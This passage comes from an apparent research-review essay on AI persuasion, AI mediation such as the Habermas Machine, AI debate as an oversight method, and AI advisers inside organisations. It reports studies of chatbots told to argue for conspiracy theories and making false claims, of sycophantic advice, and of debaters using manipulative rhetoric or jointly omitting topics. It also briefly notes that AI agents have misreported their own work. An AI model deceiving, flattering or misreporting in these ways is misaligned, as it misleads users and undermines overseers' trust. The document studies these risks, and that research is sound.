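Participants' opinions of the chatbots did little to protect them from being misled. In the first two experiments, people rated the bunking version more highly than the debunking one. In the first, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking version, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the bunking version. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the bunking version agreed with them while the debunking version challenged them. Participants found the two versions about equally unbiased, although both had instructions to argue one side.

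The paper also pools all the conversations from the four experiments in which the models did as instructed, and finds that the overall rating is 0.23 standard deviations higher for debunking. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, because the first two experiments supplied about half of those conversations. The other two would have needed to favour debunking by roughly 0.7 standard deviations, far more than any gap in the opposite direction. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, and its discussion mentions only the ratings that favour bunking. The labels in the pooled analysis may be reversed.

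The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. Debunking affected these posts more than bunking did. It reduced the share of people who would probably post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Bunking by Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in support by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, and both increases were of borderline statistical significance. Bunking by Gemini had no detectable effect.

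Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about posting something that may turn out to be false because it could damage their reputation. In support of this, debunking had the larger effect on posting even among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued for. However, the posts were imaginary, and people may be less careful on a real platform, where outrage brings attention.

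If the result holds on real platforms, AI that promotes conspiracy theories would add fewer false posts than its effect on belief would suggest. Its effect would also be harder to notice, because Community Notes and most fact-checkers respond to what people publish. They would miss a false belief that someone acquires in a private chat and keeps to themselves, though it may still influence how that person votes.

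### Why more claims persuade more

The number of facts in a conversation may explain why the same model can persuade people in both directions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers gave the models different strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and providing as much information as possible. Providing information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

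The researchers then used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to count the checkable claims and rate the accuracy of 466,769 of them. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the conditions they tested.

Most of the claims (81%) were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. At roughly 25 and 10 claims per conversation, the instructions to provide information would raise the number of accurate claims a person hears from about 8 to 16, and the number of inaccurate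 ones from about 2 to 9 or 10.

It is less clear whether the falsehoods help to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to reveal much. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, the share of false claims was about half as large for Claude as for Gemini, yet Claude changed people's beliefs at least as much, which also hints that falsehoods don't help to persuade.

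*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not significantly improve their results.

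The advantage depended on speed and length. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much material it can produce, and much less from special insight into how people think.

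Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" correlated at 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

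A chatbot's conversational manner may make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. Tools for verifying its answers made people more sceptical, but they would need to use such a tool dozens of times to check every claim in one of these conversations.

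When Costello and colleagues imposed the truth constraint, the average number of checkable claims per conversation hardly changed (12.6 before and 12.0 after), yet the effect of bunking fell by a third even where the model complied. The number of claims therefore can't be the whole explanation. The subject may explain the difference. On a question such as whether to raise a tax, both sides can find plenty of relevant facts, so a speaker can be accurate and lose little persuasiveness. The strongest evidence for a false conspiracy theory has to be invented, so a speaker who must be accurate is left with coincidences and odd details.

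### Does truth have a built-in advantage?

On average, the listeners in these experiments did not favour true arguments over false ones. Truth did have an advantage when something limited what the misleading side could say. One way to measure this is to ask how many bunking conversations a single debunking conversation would cancel out, assuming that the effects simply add up (which nobody has tested):

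| Debunking model | Bunking model | Bunking conversations cancelled by one debunking conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Free to lie | Free to lie | 12.9 / 11.9 = 1.1 |
| Truth constraint | Truth constraint | 11.0 / 4.6 = 2.4 |
| Truth constraint | Free to lie | 11.0 / 11.9 = 0.9 |

The last row is the likely situation if responsible developers adopt a truth constraint and others don't. An honest system loses little persuasiveness, but it gains no advantage over a rival that lies. A truth constraint favours true claims only if it also applies to the systems that would otherwise mislead people, which is hard to enforce when anyone can freely download models. In the 2025 experiments, extra training made an open model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

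Truth also had an advantage when somebody checked the claims afterwards. In the fourth experiment, both groups had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted any false claims from the first. This eliminated the effect of bunking but not that of debunking, presumably because most of the case against the theories was true. The correction always came last, though, and whoever speaks last may have an advantage whichever side they are on. Another AI could instead challenge false claims as they come up, which is the idea behind having AI systems debate each other before a judge.

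Persuading people of the truth may also have a longer-lasting effect, but the evidence is incomplete. In the 2024 experiment, the fall in belief was almost as large after two months. Changes in political opinion fade much faster. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after one month, and in the comparison with expert humans, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Perhaps this is because people keep hearing arguments from both sides about taxes and immigration, while someone who has learned why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong has no reason to forget it. But a false belief might last just as long if the person never came across a correction.

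Researchers paid the participants in all these studies. Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought in 2024 that few committed believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. They suggested showing AI-written answers to people who search for conspiracy theories online, or having AI accounts reply to posts that spread them. A chatbot that promotes such theories would probably find an audience more easily, because it tells curious people that their suspicions are right.

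## AI as mediator and as debater in political disagreements

A chatbot told to argue one side can persuade people of false claims almost as well as true ones. Two other designs avoid relying on a single AI advocate. An AI mediator collects the opinions of people who disagree and drafts a statement they might all accept. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right.

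### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine on British political questions in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

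The system works like a mediator who meets each side privately before proposing a deal. In a typical session, five people each spend five minutes writing a paragraph that gives their opinion and reasons on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses the paragraphs to draft 16 possible group statements. A second, smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, then predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The software counts these predicted rankings as ballots, using a voting rule called the Schulze method.

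Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara live in the city where a post claimed that crime had doubled, and disagree about policing. The model drafts three statements: hire 200 more police officers (A), hire 50 and spend the rest of the money on youth clubs (B), or spend all of it on youth clubs (C). It predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
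| Cara | B | A | C |

The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs. Ben and Cara rank B above A, so B beats A by two votes to one. Ana and Cara rank B above C, so B also beats C by two votes to one. The group therefore sees statement B. Counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie.

Other rankings can produce a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. A draft wins if its strongest chain to every other draft is at least as strong as the strongest chain back. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when a model writes 16 statements from the same five paragraphs.

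In the experiments, participants saw several winners of these simulated elections and ranked them themselves. Each person then privately criticised the group's favourite, the system wrote revised statements in response, and the group voted again. People preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. The simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win approval for the statements, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

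### Results with British groups

In all, 5,734 UK adults took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants agreed with them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

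The machine did only modestly better than amateurs, and the comparison covered only first drafts because these groups skipped the round of criticism. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it takes seconds and people needed several minutes.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage share of the group from the larger side's, so a group of five scored 20 if it split 3–2 and 60 if it split 4–1. After mediation the score rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person switching sides to turn a 3–2 split into 4–1 in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move closer. But groups also seem to have converged when they preferred a human mediator's statement,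 so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The researchers placed opinions and statements on a scale from one side of the question to the other. By this measure, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, matching the minority's share of the group, and the weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. People's own opinions, however, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so mediation can give minority opinions extra weight in the statement and still leave fewer people holding them.

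The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. An ordinary citizens' assembly hears from experts before it deliberates, but this one skipped that stage, and the Habermas Machine does no fact-checking. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. The figures don't show whether participants changed their minds about prisons because of good arguments or false ones.

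### Later versions

Work since 2024 has mostly extended or criticised the design instead of repeating the comparison with human mediators. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that keeps the vote over draft statements but lets AI agents stand in for the participants. An agent interviews its user, stores a profile, and can then join discussions that the user may not know about. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions.

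When agents wrote opinions from a stored profile, the opinions resembled one another more than when the agents first interviewed the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison included only 33 opinions from interviews, but the pattern suggests that the model's habits partly replace the user's views. If so, agreement among such agents is weak evidence that the people they represent agree.

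Some British councils are trying a related process called Waves, led by the think tank Demos and described in New Local's *Making Waves*. According to mySociety's *Waves trialling a new AI powered digital deliberation process*, Camden is using it for adult social care and South Staffordshire for its next local plan. Councils may find it hard to attract a representative group. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the final statement will represent only the people who took part.

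### Does mediation hide conflict?

Critics object that politics often involves real conflicts of interest, which a well-worded statement can hide. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the Habermas Machine overrates agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not regard consensus as the goal of deliberation. In a dispute over a local plan, homeowners who want to protect a field and renters who need new houses might all approve a statement in favour of "the right homes in the right places" without getting any closer to deciding what to do with the field.

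Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions rather than a single view. People may endorse it as a fair record of the discussion even if they reject parts of it. People also need some agreement before they can act together, and a few people can dominate an open discussion.

This reply works for statements that spell out the remaining disagreement, but the system selects drafts that people will probably approve, whether or not they do this. A vague draft can win approval because it offends nobody. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement and found a trade-off between how well the statement represented the participants and how useful it would be to a policymaker. This is weak evidence for the critics' view, because AI judges did the scoring and the comparison covered only ten discussions.

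One way around the problem is to use AI before the discussion and leave the arguing to people. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. Their groups then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a standard index of discussion quality than groups whose members had reflected alone, and 0.31 higher than groups whose members had not reflected at all. The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed.

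### Two AIs before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute when an opponent has a strong incentive to expose them. A judge who can't check an AI's claims might still be able to follow an argument about them.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each judge gave a first verdict on a claim, then watched two copies of GPT-4o argue for "true" and "false" over three rounds. Judges could question both debaters, which had scientific sources to cite. In the comparison condition, called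 consultancy, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for an answer picked at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the gaps between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The gap for sceptics could easily be due to chance. After a debate, judges who started out very confident changed 33% of their wrong verdicts, while those who started with low confidence changed 62%.

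Whether debate is worth the trouble depends on the alternative. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a consultant that argued for the correct answer, and in about 37% of sessions with one that argued for the wrong answer. With an adviser that is right with probability *q*, their accuracy would therefore be about

0.37 + 0.47*q*,

which reaches debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 70%. If judges responded to it as they did to the consultant, an AI that is right more often than that would help them more by simply arguing for its own answer. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is or who has influenced it.

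*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison as part of five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This supports the earlier result, though with only two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

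AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation from tests on code and logic problems. Debate helped an AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit. If people respond in the same way, a chatbot could provide much of the benefit of a debate by showing the best objection next to its verdict.

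### When a group agrees on something false

A mediator aims for a statement that people accept, whereas a debate is meant to reach a correct verdict. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all believe that crime has doubled, when it has risen by 12%. The model drafts a fourth statement, D, which gives the correct figure and concludes that the city needs no extra spending. All three would rank D last, so it loses 3–0 to each of the other statements and nobody sees it. The group may then happily agree on B because they wrongly believe that crime has doubled.

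The bridging algorithm behind Community Notes also measures approval, but a false note usually suits one side and annoys the other, which makes it hard to win approval from both. A false belief that everybody shares doesn't face that obstacle. A debate about whether crime had doubled would give one side a reason to produce the police figures. But there is no correct answer to how much tax people should pay for safer streets, so a mediator is better suited to that question than a debate. A council could settle the facts first, as citizens' assemblies try to do by hearing from experts, and then use a mediator.

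Carro and colleagues found that pressure to agree can reduce accuracy. When they combined human judges' separate verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. In panels of three AI judges, all copies of one model, requiring consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% even in panels where most judges had been given accurate background beliefs.

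Even when consensus was not required, outnumbered AI judges abandoned right answers more often (25.8%) than they corrected wrong ones (17.7%). The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. The researchers had assigned the judges their beliefs, so people may behave differently, but the result is a reason to collect independent verdicts before anyone looks for agreement.

### Who could bend the result

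The developer of a mediator can influence the outcome through the model that predicts people's rankings. If the model predicted that Cara would put A first and B second, A would beat both other drafts 2–1, and the group would see A instead of B. Cara could criticise A, but she couldn't vote for a draft she hadn't seen. The organisers also choose the question and the voting rule. Tessler and colleagues point out that the rule is transparent and that organisers could set it to give minorities more weight. Outsiders can inspect the rule much more easily than a model's predictions. In the virtual assembly, the researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements explained the shifts in opinion.

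Participants can interfere too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the example of someone who answers a question about Scottish independence by instructing the model to argue for leaving the UK. A model may also distort the result even when nobody interferes. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research in which AI summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions.

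Whoever writes AI debaters' instructions can give one side better rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used the technique, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

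Organisers may also be able to influence the outcome of a debate by choosing who speaks first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the order never changed within a story, so the difference may be because two of the stories were easier. Organisers can guard against an order effect by showing each order to half the judges.

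A judge would find it harder to notice something that both debaters left out. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. each used two copies of the same model as debaters. If the developer had trained that model to avoid a subject, such as the company's own products, neither copy would raise it, and the judge would see a lively debate with nothing obviously missing. Debaters from rival companies would be a better safeguard, because each could gain by raising what the other avoided.

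## AI advisers inside organisations

Mediation and debate help people who disagree openly, but inside a company or government department, people who know about a problem often keep quiet or repeat their manager's view. An AI adviser that reads the organisation's files could report what staff won't, unless the pressures that silence them also affect the AI.

### Why subordinates agree with the boss

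Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that agreeing with the boss can be a rational response to an ordinary way of judging staff. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*. A manager needs an estimate, such as how many months a project will take, and an employee who works harder at investigating gets a more accurate answer. The manager wants to reward that work but may never learn the true figure, so they can only compare the employee's estimate with their own rougher impression. The employee then gains by finding out what the manager thinks.

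Invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose the employee's investigation points to 12 months, with a typical error of one month. The manager's impression has a typical error of two months. The employee has picked up a hint that the manager expects 8 months, and such hints are typically out by one month. The best estimate weights each piece of evidence by one over its squared error. As a guide to the project, the investigation has a squared error of 1 and the hint 2² + 1² = 5, so the honest answer is

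(12 × 1 + 8 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 11.3 months.

As a guide to the manager's impression, the hint has a squared error of 1 and the investigation 5. The weights change places, and the report that pays best is

(12 × 0.2 + 8 × 1) / 1.2 = 8.7 months.

Without the hint, the employee would do best to report 12. A manager who wants the truth should therefore say nothing until the staff have reported. Hanson observes that managers with yes-men usually speak first, perhaps because their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether to keep its staff honest.

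The damage grows as information moves up a hierarchy. Suppose a team leader, a department head and a director each pass on bad news 70% of the time. The chief executive then hears it only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so silence is weak evidence that a project is going well. If 40% of projects are failing, a project about which the chief executive has heard no bad news still has a 30% chance of being one of them.

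### Markets that rewarded accuracy

Companies have tried to get around this problem with internal prediction markets. Employees trade a contract that pays $1 (or a unit of play money) if, say, a project meets its deadline, and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 54 cents means the traders collectively put the chance at about 54%. The payout depends on what happens, so traders aren't rewarded for simply agreeing with the boss.

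Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest:

| Company | Who could trade | Main subjects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All employees | Company goals, such as user numbers and launch dates | Raffle with $10,000 of prizes a quarter |
| Ford | Staff with relevant expertise | Weekly car sales, and focus groups' reactions to new features | Draw for several $100 gift certificates |
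| Koch Industries | 58 invited employees | Economic indicators, commodity prices and political events | Publicity for the best traders |

Ford already employed experts to forecast sales, which allowed a direct comparison. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', so its typical miss was about 13% smaller. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The markets at Google and Koch also beat in-house experts, but those experts were only choosing the ranges of answers for traders to bet on and may not have tried as hard.

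Prices in Google's markets were too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company. Members of a project's team and their friends made 10% of the trades and tended to be optimistic. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more profit. The bias had disappeared by the end of the period studied, because experienced traders bet against it and weaker ones dropped out. Ford's markets on new features were also too optimistic, particularly about features that staff disagreed about. These markets closed before anyone could see whether they would improve.

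At least one prediction market changed a decision. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders in its internal market gave the next attempt poor odds. An executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Managers then revised their plans for the post and filled it that quarter.

### Why companies gave them up

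Hanson, who pioneered the design of these markets, says organisations have run about 100 trials. In an interview with Hanania in *Futarchy*, he said that the markets were usually at least as accurate as existing methods, that most users were satisfied and that costs were modest, but that the organisation then usually shut the market down. He compares a market to a very knowledgeable person with no political sense who sits in on executives' meetings and blurts out whatever is relevant. Managers form alliances to support one another's projects, and they don't want that support to depend on a price that may change next week. In *Heads In The Sand*, he adds that managers of failed projects like to say nobody could have foreseen the failure, and that a public record of the odds makes this difficult.

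This explanation blames the customers, and Hanson has an interest in doing so because he designs the product. He was also less certain in 2014. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014), he said it was unclear why firms resisted, and suggested that people in power might not want markets to spread privileged information. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, were much surer that the markets fail to catch on than they were of the reason. They point to clumsy software and the difficulty of writing questions that are both precise and useful. They also note that managers might not notice if a market made their decisions 20% better, which suggests that Ford's gain in accuracy would have been easy to miss.

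Google's experience supports several of these explanations. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* is an account by Schwarz, who founded the company's second market. The first market closed in 2011 because its creators wanted to make it a public product, were blocked by US gambling law, and moved on to other jobs. Office politics had little to do with the closure.

Hanson's account better fits what happened at Waymo, a self-driving car company that had split off from Google. Schwarz showed a vice-president some forecasts of safety measures. The vice-president agreed they would help divisions share information, but said his division's goal was to restrict it.

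At Google, Schwarz offered the second market to managers who forecast the demand for data centres. Most accepted that it would make their forecasts more accurate. But the company rewarded them for forecasts that were transparent and easy to adjust, and the existing process also determined which parts of the business got scarce computing power. About 15,000 employees had placed bets by late 2022. Before ChatGPT appeared, they were betting on questions about Google's own language models, but executives needed forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI.

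### What an AI adviser could do better

An AI system can read the original documents, so it doesn't have to rely on three people to pass on the bad news. It also has no promotion to seek or colleagues to protect, which may lead staff to withhold bad news. In the earlier example, suppose an AI adviser reads the project's files and spots the problem 70% of the time, independently of what the staff do. The chance that the chief executive hears about the problem would rise from 34% to 80%.

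An AI adviser can also make forecasts without the dozens of busy employees that a prediction market needs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, which is a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten, so an organisation would need to choose its forecaster carefully. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the interim standings in the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places.

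In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion from a different test. (Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that conclusion, saying that language models have not matched the firm's superforecasters in work for clients. Clients' questions are closer to what an organisation would ask, but Good Judgment admits that its sample is small, and it sells human forecasts.

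Both Metaculus contests concern public events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. An AI adviser should therefore do well on the questions about competitors that Google's market neglected. But whether an internal project will finish on time may depend on things employees know and have never written down. A market can collect that knowledge by rewarding people who use it. An AI system could interview the staff instead, but they might be as guarded with it as they are with their managers.

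Forethought has sketched three "tools for strategic awareness" for individuals and organisations. The first would answer questions about the future as quickly as a search engine, with probabilities as good as a superforecaster's. The second would let people explore the likely consequences of different plans. The third would automate the analysis of publicly available information (open-source intelligence, or OSINT). A related tool, automated deep briefings, would prepare the relevant facts before a decision, as an executive assistant does. The 2026 results suggest that the first tool is already feasible for many public questions.

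These tools would also be less disruptive than a prediction market. Google displayed its market prices on its intranet home page, where every employee could see them. A manager can ask an AI system for the odds in private, so nobody is embarrassed. That removes one of the obstacles to adoption that Hanson identified, but it also lets the manager ignore the answer and still claim that nobody could have foreseen a failure.

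### Sycophantic advice

Training can turn an AI adviser into a yes-man by creating much the same incentive as Prendergast's manager does. When people rate a model's answers during post-training and can't check them, they tend to prefer answers that match their own impressions, and the model learns to give those answers.

The largest test of how sycophancy affects decisions had more encouraging results than most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations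 closer together when they used the chatbot than when they decided without it. On questions with a right answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

A slanted adviser can still be informative. If supporting arguments outnumber opposing ones by 63%, about 38% of the arguments go against the user, which is more than many managers hear from their staff. Users also seem to discount some of the flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the two groups converged less but still ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone. Users found this version less useful and less enjoyable. The standard version was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, so the main result probably isn't specific to one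 chatbot.

People find it harder to correct for slanted evidence when they can't see how the AI chose it. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Examples that fitted their current guess made them more confident without bringing them closer to the rule. Confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds even with an ordinary GPT model that was not told to flatter them. Random examples helped more because some contradicted the participants' guesses.

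The same thing could happen to a manager who suspects that a supplier is causing most of a factory's delays. Suppose the supplier is responsible for either 80% or 20% of them. The manager asks for examples, and the adviser lists five delays that the supplier caused. If the adviser picked them at random, they would be strong evidence, favouring the higher figure by 4⁵, or about 1,000 to 1. But if the adviser picked them because they fitted the manager's theory, they are almost no evidence, since a factory with many delays would probably have five such examples either way. The manager would do better to ask for a random sample, or for the share of all delays the supplier caused.

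Sycophancy may also make disputes between colleagues harder to settle. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, people were less willing to repair the conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI than to one designed not to be sycophantic. Two department heads who each consult a flattering AI about the other could become more stubborn.

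That result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's. They compared ordinary AI advice with no advice, whereas the conflict study compared a flattering AI with a more candid one. An ordinary chatbot may improve a manager's judgement and still give worse advice than a more candid one would.

None of these experiments took place inside a company or a ministry, where advice affects budgets and careers. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote in October 2026 that there was very little evidence on how sycophantic AI affects decision-making. A useful field study would give an AI adviser to some departments but not others, and record whether bad news reached senior leaders sooner and whether anyone acted on it.

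Organisations may also find it harder to keep the manager's opinion from the adviser than Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests. Prendergast's model implies that the manager should hide this opinion, and someone using a public chatbot can do so by asking a neutral question. But reading the company's email, which lets an adviser bypass the hierarchy, may also expose it to the manager's opinion and so enable it to flatter the manager. A manager could reduce this risk by using a separate copy of the adviser that can read the project's files but not the manager's own messages.

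AI agents that carry out tasks have sometimes misreported their own work, so managers need to check an AI adviser's account of what it did.

### Who controls the adviser, and who writes for it

Managers decide which files the adviser can read and, through its system prompt, what it leaves out. Suppose the director in the earlier example allows it to read only the reports that reach the director's office. Two people have already filtered those reports, so they contain the bad news 49% of the time. If the adviser spots bad news in the reports 70% of the time, it would find it in 34% of cases overall, no better than a third person passing on the reports. The chief executive might still trust the adviser more, believing that it had read everything.

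A board could protect itself by choosing the adviser's sources and instructions, recording any changes to them, and receiving its reports directly. It could also expect a forecast for every large project each month, so that a missing one would be a warning. Hanson notes in *Fail Faster* that bosses like to suppress early signs of failure but find this hard to do with standard measures such as cost accounts. Comparing past forecasts with what happened would give the board the best evidence of whether to trust the adviser. These measures would not protect an organisation whose board wants the adviser to be slanted.

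Employees can influence the adviser too, because they write the documents it reads. A team leader who knows this might describe a failed test as "rescheduled", or discuss the failure only by phone. If half the bad news is missing from the files, the adviser's chance of finding a problem falls from 70% to 35%, and the chance that the chief executive hears of it by any route falls from 80% to 57%. Staff may also warn their managers less often if they assume the AI will do it, which would reduce the benefit further.

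A manager who judges staff by whether they agree with the AI would recreate the yes-man problem and make it easier for staff to conform. In Prendergast's model, the employee has to guess what the manager thinks. If the manager relies on an AI system that everyone can use, the employee can ask it the same question and copy the answer. The manager then receives what looks like independent confirmation from someone who hasn't investigated the question.

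Prediction markets had some protection against both problems, because anyone who knew better could profit by betting against an optimistic insider. A company could combine the two methods by publishing the AI's forecast as an opening price and paying employees who improve on it. Employees would then have a reason to reveal information that isn't in the files, and the AI could do some of the work that made markets expensive to run. But the forecasts would be public again, and managers who dislike being contradicted would have the same reasons as before to shut the market down.

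## Chatbots tested on news, elections and foreign propaganda

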